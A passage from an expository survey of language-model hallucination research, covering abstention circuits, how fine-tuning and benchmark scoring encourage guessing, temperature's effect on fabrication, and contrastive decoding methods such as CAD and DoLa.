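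The circuit also contains information that the final margin loses. A small classifier given the circuit's separate contributions was 81.4 percent accurate at identifying whether a question was answerable, compared with 69.2 percent for the sign of the margin. The same kind of classifier reached only 69.4 percent when given randomly chosen components from outside the circuit. Most of the improvement came from needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0 to 12.7 percent. The published accuracies imply that unsupported answers fell only from about 30 to 25 percent, so even the classifier using the circuit misses many questions on which the model should abstain.

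### When a name seems familiar

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognises the person or thing in a question. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few directions from a large learned set. They asked Google's Gemma 2 base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

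At the last token of a name, some directions were active almost only for known items and others almost only for unknown ones. The same directions distinguished known from unknown items in all four types. One "unknown" direction was active for an invented player, Wilson Brown, an invented film, "20 Angry Men", and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then added these directions to the hidden states of the assistant version of the smallest model. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly all questions about unknown items, and it also declined to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James. When the researchers added the "known" direction, the model gave Wilson Brown a birth date of 1 August 1994, although it had previously declined the question. Across the test set, however, the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. The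 added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in larger models.

These directions also affect recall. The attention heads that carry facts from a name to the start of the answer attend less to unknown names. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known names. This gives a causal explanation for part of the correlation Yuksekgonul and colleagues had observed between attention and accuracy.

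*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, links these results to a circuit that Anthropic researchers described in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In that model, any question from a user activates features that lead to a refusal by default, but "known entity" features suppress them. Claude therefore declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name was unfamiliar, but answered for Michael Jordan.

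This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer when the Anthropic researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough. The forum post reports a related error in Gemma, which places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when asked in Arabic. Steering the familiarity features also affected this wrong answer, so the features do not depend on the stored fact being correct.

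Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline to answer a question in that language, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident it should be.

In all these accounts, a network can contain information about a gap before it writes the first token and still answer. *Abstention geometry*, a forum post on Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model represents a question's answerability separately from its own tendency to abstain. The accounts differ on the starting point. Claude starts from abstention, which familiarity cancels, whereas in the ten models Nguyen and colleagues studied, a push towards answering builds up first and abstention has to overcome it.

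The two studies differ in their models, questions and methods. A question about next year's election may contain only familiar names, so a check for unfamiliar names would give the model no reason to abstain. The layer-by-layer totals measure only a component's direct effect on the two competing logits. If a signal of unfamiliarity arises early but acts through a later layer, the totals attribute its effect to the later layer, and abstention appears to start late. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Ferrando and colleagues tested the other group's kind of question, so it remains unclear whether they found parts of the same mechanism.

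### The default guess that fine-tuning teaches

The "known" and "unknown" directions came from base models but changed the behaviour of assistant models. Post-training apparently connected an existing signal to a new response. The response that post-training teaches depends on the training examples.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning examples that require facts the base model lacks. The model has no stored link between such a question and its answer, so it cannot easily learn the right response to each one. It can still reduce its loss by learning which responses are common among unfamiliar examples. The best single guess for all of them is

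$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

where s_i is the target response or reward for example i, and P is a set of response probabilities that ignores the question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this guess for any unfamiliar question.

One experiment used Llama 2 7B and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with two versions of the training data. In the first, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were evenly divided among A, B, C and D. In the second, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the model trained on the second moved towards B and C.

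An experiment on TriviaQA compared three sets of training labels. When every example was labeled with its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labeled "I don't know" instead, the model abstained more on unfamiliar questions. The third set had just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and the resulting model's abstentions did not depend on familiarity either. The effect therefore depended on which examples were labeled "I don't know", not just on how many.

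A developer who fine-tunes a model on detailed biographies of obscure people may teach it to make up details whenever it lacks them, even if every biography is correct. Under greedy decoding, the model then outputs the most probable version of that default guess.

Training on unfamiliar facts can also damage existing knowledge. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) reports that during fine-tuning, models learn new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with what they already know. As they learn the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rises in proportion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible reason from earlier work, which found that newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. This resembles the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar names.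 Unlike the default guess, which occurs on questions the model could never answer, this effect produces wrong answers to questions it could once answer.

### When guessing is the best policy

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule. Some answer must have at least a small chance of being correct, so its expected score is above zero.

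Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention still scores zero. If the best available answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise the threshold to 75 and 90 percent. For a guess at an unknown birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

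Kang and colleagues tested this kind of incentive with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the models guessed more when abstaining also scored −3 and abstained more when it scored 0. Under the first rule, as under ordinary grading, guessing is better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being correct. Under the second, answering is better only if 2p exceeds 3(1 − p), where p is the probability of being correct, so p must be above 60 percent. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 points on average.

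Greedy decoding has no confidence threshold below which the model abstains, so training has to make the abstaining token the most probable one whenever the best answer is too unlikely to be right. This requires the network to estimate its chance of being right before it has written an answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's scoring guide could rate a fair answer with factual errors above one that did not help the user. They argue that developers choose data, methods and models by such scores, and so end up favouring models that guess.

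One proposal is to use "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. For example, a prompt might say that a wrong answer loses 3 points or, equivalently, that an abstention earns 75 percent of the credit. The model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they are penalized heavily.

### Abstention and error in recent models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA and also tested whether ordinary scoring would favour a simple check for invented answers. The model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table's rates for wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, and rounding may shift them by about a point.

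| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained when it lacked an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often, yet 45 percent of the answers it gave were wrong. The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors in every model. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

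These figures come from default settings, which normally use sampling. The check depends on sampling because greedy decoding would usually give the same answer twice, even if the model had invented it.

Results from two smaller OpenAI models show how willingness to guess affects error rates separately from knowledge. With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and abstained on 63.2 percent. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8 percent correctly and o4-mini 20.2 percent, and both were wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Since the two models had almost the same success when told to guess, GPT-5-mini's much lower error rate under the ordinary prompt came from abstaining.

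Stating a penalty of 1 point per error in the prompt improved the four larger models' average scores under that rule. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini and Claude improved less. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had always abstained. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were correct, although the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75 percent confident.

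### Objections to the incentive account

The SimpleQA experiment shows which scoring rules would favour a check for invented answers. It does not show that past scoring caused the models to guess, because nobody varied the tests developers used while building the models. In their companion article, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kang and colleagues provide better causal evidence because they changed only the reward for abstaining, but they did so in a single small model.

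Incentives also cannot explain all the behaviour, because models would never abstain if right-or-wrong grading fully determined how they respond. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of SimpleQA, and the ten models in the circuit study leaned towards abstaining on 29 percent of the questions they could have answered, so developers evidently train for other goals as well. The needless abstentions in the circuit study, together with the negative scores under stated penalties, suggest that models also often misjudge which questions they can answer. A stronger penalty for errors would make such a model abstain more, but the model would then give fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

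The evidence for open rubrics also has a weakness. At a penalty of zero, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The accuracy gains of 1 or 2 points at that penalty therefore come from choosing between answers, and do not show that a model can abstain more and keep its accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how serious an error would be. An assistant usually has to infer this from the question, and an error about a lift's weight limit matters more than one about an abbreviation. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged replies such as "I would guess 14 March", which give the user both an answer and a warning that it may be wrong.

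## Greedy decoding compared with sampling

Developers often set the temperature to zero, hoping to reduce invented facts. Whether this works is easy to test by asking the same model the same questions at several temperatures. In most recent tests, temperatures between 0 and 1 produced only small differences in unsupported output, and whether the higher temperatures gave more or less of it varied between tests. In the snowballing tests, for example, GPT-4 made only slightly fewer errors with sampling than under greedy decoding.

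### Questions with no answer in the documents

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran the largest of these tests, on 35 open-weight models. Under a method Roig had developed earlier, a program fills a database with invented facts and then uses templates to write documents from it. The models cannot know these facts from training, and a program can score every answer without a human or another model as judge.

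Some questions have no answer in the documents because they ask about an entity that no document mentions or a detail that a particular document leaves out. Roig's fabrication rate is the percentage of these probe questions that a model gets wrong. A lucky guess also counts as fabrication, so the rate measures unsupported output more directly than a count of false answers.

Each model ran eight times at each temperature (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1). The table uses each model's best temperature and hardware at each document length. The last column covers only the 11 models that ran at all three lengths.

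| Document length in tokens | Models | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% | Median of the same 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35 | 1.2% | 7 | 23.3% |
| 128,000 | 26 | 3.2% | 5 | 22.1% |
| 200,000 | 11 | 10.3% | 0 | 41.0% |

The lowest fabrication rate rises partly because GLM 4.5, the best model at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, was not run at 200,000. Among the 11 models that were, the median rate hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000. GLM 4.6's rate rose most, from 7 to 70 percent.

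Fabrication depended far more on the model than on the temperature. At 32,000 tokens, fabrication rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GLM 4.5 to 78.3 percent for Granite 4.0 H Tiny. Skill at finding facts does not explain the range. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90 percent of single-document questions correctly, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated on 3.4 percent of the probe questions and Llama on 49.5 percent. Roig suggests that models learn to resist fabrication separately from finding facts, through specific training.

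### Whether higher temperatures reduce fabrication

Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, based on 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The lowest fabrication rate came at a temperature of 0.4, 0.7 or 1 in 48 combinations (53 percent) and at zero in the other 42 (47 percent). These are not counts of models, since a model that ran at three lengths on two kinds of chip contributes six combinations.

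The count also favors sampling because it compares three sampling settings with only one greedy setting. If temperature had no effect, temperature zero would do best by chance in about 25 percent of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23. It did best in 42 on fabrication and in 54, or 60 percent, on overall accuracy, both more than chance would predict.

However, the 25 percent figure assumes that the four temperature settings are interchangeable. If fabrication instead rose steadily with temperature in half the models and fell steadily in the other half, temperature 0 would produce the least fabrication in half the models rather than a quarter, even though temperature would have no effect on average.

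Temperature zero may also come first more often because its results vary more. Eight sampled runs average over different answers to each question, while eight greedy runs mostly repeat the same answer, so one lucky answer can count eight times. A setting with more variable results comes both first and last more often. A share of 47 percent is therefore compatible with greedy decoding helping slightly, having no average effect or hurting slightly, and does not establish that sampling reduces fabrication.

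Ties and noise make the count harder to interpret. On AMD chips, DeepSeek V3.1 had the same fabrication rate, 14.38 percent, at temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects this was caused by a fault in an older version of the software running the model. The two sides of the count add up to 90, so any tie for the best result must have been counted on one side, but Roig gives no rule for this. At temperature zero, Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 24.0 percent of probe questions on one Nvidia server and 21.6 percent on another of the same type. This 2.4-point gap is noise, and it is as large as many of the apparent temperature effects.

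A better test would compare each model's fabrication rate at temperature zero with its rate at one other temperature. Roig reports such figures only for DeepSeek V3.1, whose rate rose with temperature. On Nvidia chips at 32,000 tokens, it rose from 6.35 to 8.43 percent. On AMD chips at 128,000 tokens, it rose from 7.71 percent at temperature zero to 9.79 percent at temperature 1.

For seven other models, Roig gives the rate at zero and, separately, the lowest rate at any temperature. These figures are for 32,000 tokens.

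| Model | At zero, Nvidia | At zero, AMD | Lowest at any temperature, on any chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.59% | 1.88% | 1.19% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.70% | 3.37% | 3.37% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.68% | 7.04% | 7.04% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.93% | 13.00% | 12.20% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.82% | 20.24% | 19.84% |
| Qwen3 235B (8-bit version) | 25.25% | 24.31% | 23.31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.87% | 28.57% | 26.49% |

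For GLM 4.5 Air and GLM 4.6, no result had a lower fabrication rate than temperature zero on AMD chips. For the other five models, the lowest rate was 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points below the better of the two rates at temperature zero, and less than 3 points below the worse one. Choosing the best temperature therefore could not have reduced fabrication by as much as 3 points, and part of the gap comes from picking the lowest of many noisy results.

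The effects on overall accuracy were also small. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four temperatures was about 2 points. Roig later calls this a 2-point advantage for temperature zero, but a model's highest score could come from any of the four temperatures.

Temperature probably explains only part of the 2-point spread. At temperature zero, accuracy on Nvidia and AMD chips differed by an average of 0.58 points. If that difference is random noise, four scores at the same temperature would typically span about 1 point. A few models were much more sensitive to temperature, with accuracy varying by 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B and 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

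### Loops with long documents

Temperature has a clearer effect on whether a model finishes its answer. In a loop, greedy decoding keeps returning to the same top-ranked continuation, and Roig counted any reply that reached the length limit as a loop. Very few replies looped at 32,000 tokens, but some models looped often with longer documents.

| Model | Document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
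|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

These are five of the ten cases that Roig selected for their strong effects. In eight of the ten, loops became less common with each increase in temperature. GLM 4.7 had the largest ratio, with a loop rate 48 times higher at temperature zero than at 1 (about 1 reply in 39, compared with 1 in 2,000). Llama 3.1 8B had a ratio of only 7, but 14 percent of its replies looped at zero.

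Readers usually notice a looping reply but not an invented birthplace. Loops may also have inflated the fabrication rate at temperature zero, if the scoring counts a cut-off reply to a probe question as wrong even when the model has invented nothing. Roig suggests a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise. The loop rates support this suggestion better than the fabrication counts do.

### Long answers with citations

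The correct reply to Roig's probe questions is simply that the documents do not contain the answer. Models have more opportunities to invent details when they write long answers from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, in which models were told to cite a source for every factual claim.

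Another model then extracted claims from the replies, searched the web and read the cited sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source did not exist or did not fully support it. In programming, a whole reply counted as a hallucination if it used, for example, a software package or function that does not exist. The researchers repeated the test at different temperatures with Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight model GLM 4.7.

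| Subject | GLM 4.7, T = 0 | GLM 4.7, T = 0.6 | GLM 4.7, T = 1 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 0 | Claude Opus 4.5, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 67.7% | 64.6% | 69.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| Research | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Medicine | 90.9% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Programming | 59.2% | 60.3% | 57.5% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Average | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% | 59.6% |

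Neither model's average changed by more than 0.4 points. Rates within a single subject varied by up to 4.8 points, but in no consistent direction. Each rate comes from at most 1,500 claims, or 600 replies in programming, so chance could easily shift the difference between two averages by a point. The test is good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed one as small as those in Roig's data.

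GLM 4.7's hallucination rate also varied greatly with the task and the definition used. Its average rate in this test was 77 percent, but it fabricated on 16 percent of Roig's probe questions at 32,000 tokens and its best temperature. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. A low fabrication rate on Roig's probe questions therefore does not guarantee that a model will abstain when it lacks a fact about a real person.

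### False details in medical prompts

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would accept an error in the prompt. They created 300 patient descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or medical condition that does not exist. Six models responded under three conditions: default settings, temperature zero, and an added warning that the prompt might contain mistakes.

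According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a reply counted as a hallucination if it endorsed an invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. Replies that expressed doubt or omitted the detail did not count.

Under default settings, the average hallucination rate was 66 percent. The warning lowered it to 44 percent, and lowered GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 percent. Setting the temperature to zero did not significantly reduce the average rate. With 1,800 replies in each condition, the study could have missed a difference of less than about 3 percentage points.

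Unlike temperature, the warning could change which token ranked first, because it changed the model's input. *Bridging the gap*, a guide to using language models in healthcare, cites a related finding by Patel and colleagues that temperature did not significantly affect how consistently models performed across clinical tasks.

### Why the average can stay the same

An unchanged average can hide large changes in how a model answers individual questions. In an example with invented numbers, a model that samples has a 90 percent chance of accepting a false detail in 66 percent of prompts, and a 20 percent chance in the rest. Its overall error rate is

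$$0.66 \times 0.90 + 0.34 \times 0.20 \approx 0.66$$

If a single choice between two tokens decides whether the model accepts the detail, greedy decoding always accepts it in the first group and never in the second. Its error rate is also 66 percent, because making the likely errors certain and removing the unlikely ones cancel out. Greedy decoding would do worse than sampling if there were more prompts where the error is likely but not certain, and better if there were more where it is possible but unlikely. Studies that use different questions can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

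*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident wrong answers from a Mistral model and a Qwen model, sampling ten new answers at each temperature. At temperatures up to 0.5, the models repeated the same wrong name or other entity in 82 to 86 percent of samples. At 0.7, Mistral repeated it in 68 percent of samples and Qwen in 72 percent, and the correct entity appeared in fewer than 7.1 percent.

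So at least a fifth of the samples at temperature 0.7 contained neither the original error nor the right answer. When sampling changed the answer, it usually did not correct it. These figures apply to confident errors, so they probably overstate how often models repeat less certain ones. Sampling also rarely found Peebles in the toy memory.

### Studies that find more errors at higher temperatures

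Researchers often assume that higher temperatures cause more hallucination. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites earlier work for the claim that they typically do. The evidence for this depends on the task, the range of temperatures and the measure of error.

Nayeon Lee and colleagues (2022) compared greedy decoding with nucleus sampling in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*. Nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share p. Greedy decoding produced fewer factual errors but more repetition when models continued text freely. Ivgi and colleagues later found the same trade-off when models ran out of facts for a list.

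Lee and colleagues proposed a compromise called factual-nucleus sampling, which reduces randomness as a sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence, the share is

$$p_t = \max\left(\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\right)$$

where λ sets how fast the share shrinks and ω is its minimum. With p and λ both at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the first token comes from a set that covers 90 percent of the probability and the fifth from one that covers 59 percent. From the twelfth token, the share stays at 30 percent until the next sentence begins. The idea is that a sentence can open in many ways without being false, whereas a name or date later in it has to fit what came before.

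Low temperatures also gave better results in a study of molecule descriptions. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules from text codes for their structure, at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. As the temperature rose, the descriptions agreed less with reference texts. However, another model generated those texts, so the score measures agreement with that model, not truth directly. The scores were also low, with six of the seven models in the study between 7 and 14 percent at the default temperature of 0.6.

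Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found no clear trend when GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrote 25 invented résumés to suit job descriptions. Programs checked the results for unsupported additions, such as software that did not exist when the applicant held the job. Most of the errors the programs detected were names of cloud services from a provider that the résumé's original entry for that job had not mentioned.

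Without safeguards, résumés averaged 2.48 detected errors at temperature zero, 1.72 at 0.7 and 1.80 at 1. The margin of error for the first figure was ±1.50, so the apparent fall may be due to chance. With safeguards, the average rose from 0.12 at temperature zero to 0.24 at 1, but this was an increase from only three errors to six across all 25 résumés.

Temperatures well above 1 do more harm. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to simulate people in business experiments at temperatures from 0.5 to 4, and found that high temperatures often led to hallucinations. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model that simulated shoppers gave erratic and nonsensical answers at temperatures above 1.8.

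The softmax formula shows why output can deteriorate so quickly as temperature rises. Suppose one sensible token has a logit 20 points higher than each of 100,000 unsuitable tokens. At temperature 1, the unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of about 0.02 percent. At 1.8, dividing by the temperature shrinks the gap to 11.1, and their combined probability rises to 60 percent.

The temperature at which text becomes incoherent varies between models. *The Alignment Paradox* reports incoherent text at a temperature of 1, whereas the models in Fan and colleagues' test had almost the same hallucination rates at 1 as at zero. Readers are less likely to believe nonsense than a plausible invented fact, so the two are different problems. A study that counts both as hallucination will find a larger effect of temperature than one that counts only plausible errors.

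### Models that restrict the temperature

Users of some models cannot choose greedy decoding. Fan and colleagues ran most of their models at temperature zero, but report that they could not set the temperature for OpenAI's GPT models. They left Google's Gemini 3 models at the default of 1 because Google strongly recommends it. According to the guidance they quote, a lower setting "may lead to unexpected behavior, such as looping or degraded performance", particularly in complex mathematics or reasoning. Roig found a similar problem with looping in other companies' models, but did not test any of Google's.

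These restrictions applied to models available in early 2026, and developers can change them with each release. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can still use greedy decoding because they control the decoding software. When some models have a fixed or recommended temperature, a comparison between companies may have to mix greedy decoding with sampling, as Fan and colleagues' main results do. In the two models they tested at several temperatures, changing the temperature moved the average by less than half a point, while different models' averages without web search ranged from 54 to 85 percent.

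## Decoding methods that rescore the candidate tokens

Rescoring methods, unlike changes in temperature, can change which token ranks first. At each step, they compute a second set of scores without part of the input or the model, such as the source document or the model's later layers. They then raise the scores of the tokens that drop most in the second set, and greedy decoding picks the top token under the new scores.

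Each way of weakening the model for comparison tests a proposed cause of error. For example, if comparing the token scores with and without a document corrects an answer, the document had already affected the scores, but something else outweighed it.

### Context-aware decoding

In *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023), LLaMA answered that Argentina had won two World Cups, although the prompt contained a text that listed three. To correct such errors, the paper introduced context-aware decoding (CAD). The program runs the model twice at each step, once with the document in the prompt and once without it, and combines the two logits for each token y:

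$$\text{score}(y) = z_{\text{with}}(y) + \alpha\,\big(z_{\text{with}}(y) - z_{\text{without}}(y)\big)$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The program adds the chosen token to both prompts and repeats the process. CAD gives extra weight to the document relative to the model's prior.

Suppose a user supplies a page that gives Silas Orrell's birthplace as Ludlow, and the model produces these invented logits:

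| Token | With the page | Without the page | Difference | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5.10 |
| Ludlow | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.25 |

Ordinary greedy decoding writes "London". CAD writes "Ludlow" at any α above about 0.15.

The same formula can displace a right answer. Suppose the model learned Orrell's birthplace in training, so "Ludlow" has a logit of 6 with or without the page. The page also mentions Shropshire, which raises that token's logit from 2 to 5. At α = 0.5, CAD leaves "Ludlow" at 6 but raises "Shropshire" to 6.5, because it boosts only tokens whose logits the page increases.

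Shi and colleagues compared CAD with greedy decoding on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which the right name has been replaced by another. The expected answer is the replacement. With α = 1, CAD raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which was trained to follow instructions, improved only from 73.0 to 77.1 percent, and its accuracy on the original passages fell from 85.5 to 82.5 percent.

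*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reran CAD on newer models and proposed a variant with two contrasts. The first replaces the passage with an irrelevant one, and the second replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B under greedy decoding. AdaCAD is an earlier variant that adjusts the strength of the contrast at each step.

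| Method | Passages altered to state something false | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 55.9 | 72.3 |
| CAD | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| AdaCAD | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| Two contrasts | 66.6 | 74.6 |

The first column measures faithfulness to the prompt, since the expected answers are factually false. If the document is unreliable, CAD would make errors more common.

Some of the gain on ordinary passages comes from shorter answers. Most of the scores measure word overlap with a short reference answer. Mistral often replied in full sentences, and every contrastive method shortened its replies. In the paper's main tests, which used sampling, the two-contrast method raised Mistral's score on ordinary passages from 63.7 to 70.7 but lowered Llama's from 79.7 to 78.0. The method also took about three times as long as ordinary decoding.

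Those tests covered six models. On ordinary passages, CAD corrected 15 percent of the wrong answers but made 7 percent of the right ones wrong. In one example, the question was who plays Zoey in a film, and the passage read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Llama correctly named the actor under ordinary sampling but answered "Zooey Rice" with CAD.

If a strong prior causes these errors, rescoring should help most where the model has memorised a competing answer. Lee and colleagues checked this on NQ-Swap by asking the models the questions without a passage. Their method gained 10.3 points on questions the models could answer from memory and 6.7 points on the others. The difference supports the explanation, but the 6.7-point gain shows that a memorised answer was not the only obstacle.

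Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, studied passages that are related to a question but do not answer it. Asked when the United States normalised relations with China, a model correctly answered 1 January 1979. When given a passage that mentioned a 1978 announcement, it answered "1978" with both ordinary greedy decoding and CAD.

At each token, their remedy uses either the scores computed with the passage or those computed without it, and contrasts the two only if neither set is decisive. It used the contrast for 1 to 2 percent of tokens. On a sample of 100 questions with misleading passages, however, it raised Llama's accuracy only from 29 to 31 percent, while accuracy without the passage was 50 percent. When Lee and colleagues tested the method with sampling, it changed average scores by no more than 0.3 points.

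### Comparing late layers with early ones

A fact stored in the model's weights can't be removed as easily as a document in the prompt, so *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie et al., 2023) used the model's early layers as the handicapped version. The paper argues that early layers mainly supply words that fit the sentence, while later layers add more of the factual knowledge.

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", first turns the hidden states of several earlier layers into token probabilities, using the output vectors that normally apply only to the last layer. It selects the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. It then scores each token by how much its probability rose between the two layers:

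$$\text{score}(y) = \log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(y)}{q_{\text{early}}(y)} \quad\text{if}\quad q_{\text{final}}(y) \ge 0.1\,\max_v q_{\text{final}}(v)$$

All other tokens are excluded. Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | Score |
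|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.125 | 0.12 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 2.08 |
| Tacoma | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 300 | Excluded |

Ordinary greedy decoding outputs "Seattle", while DoLa outputs "Olympia". "Tacoma" has the largest ratio, but DoLa excludes it because its final probability is below the cutoff of 0.045. If that probability had been 0.05, DoLa would have output "Tacoma".

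The cutoff also limits which errors DoLa can correct. If the top token has a probability above 10/11, or about 91 percent, no other token can have a tenth of that probability, so none passes the cutoff and DoLa keeps the top token. In the toy memory, where "Kelso" had a probability of 99.9 percent, DoLa would still write "Kelso".

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 percentage points. When asked for the date the Declaration of Independence was officially signed, the 33-billion-parameter model output 4 July 1776 with greedy decoding and the correct date, 2 August, with DoLa.

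Much of that model's improvement came from answering more often. DoLa reduced the share of "I have no comment" replies from 38.1 to 8.2 percent, and it also reduced the share of truthful replies from 62.5 to 56.4 percent. When asked about the effects of red shoes, the model declined to comment without DoLa, but with it answered that they make it harder to hide. The smallest model rarely declined to comment with or without DoLa, and its share of truthful replies rose from 30.4 to 42.1 percent.

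DoLa added at most 8 percent to the running time. It tended to repeat sentences in long chains of reasoning, so the researchers added a repetition penalty. Choosing the early layer at random gave worse results than not using DoLa.

Later tests on newer models found smaller gains in factual recall. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, compared DoLa with greedy decoding and with their own method, which skips a few of the model's layers instead of stopping early. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent:

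| Test | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact answers | 67.0 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
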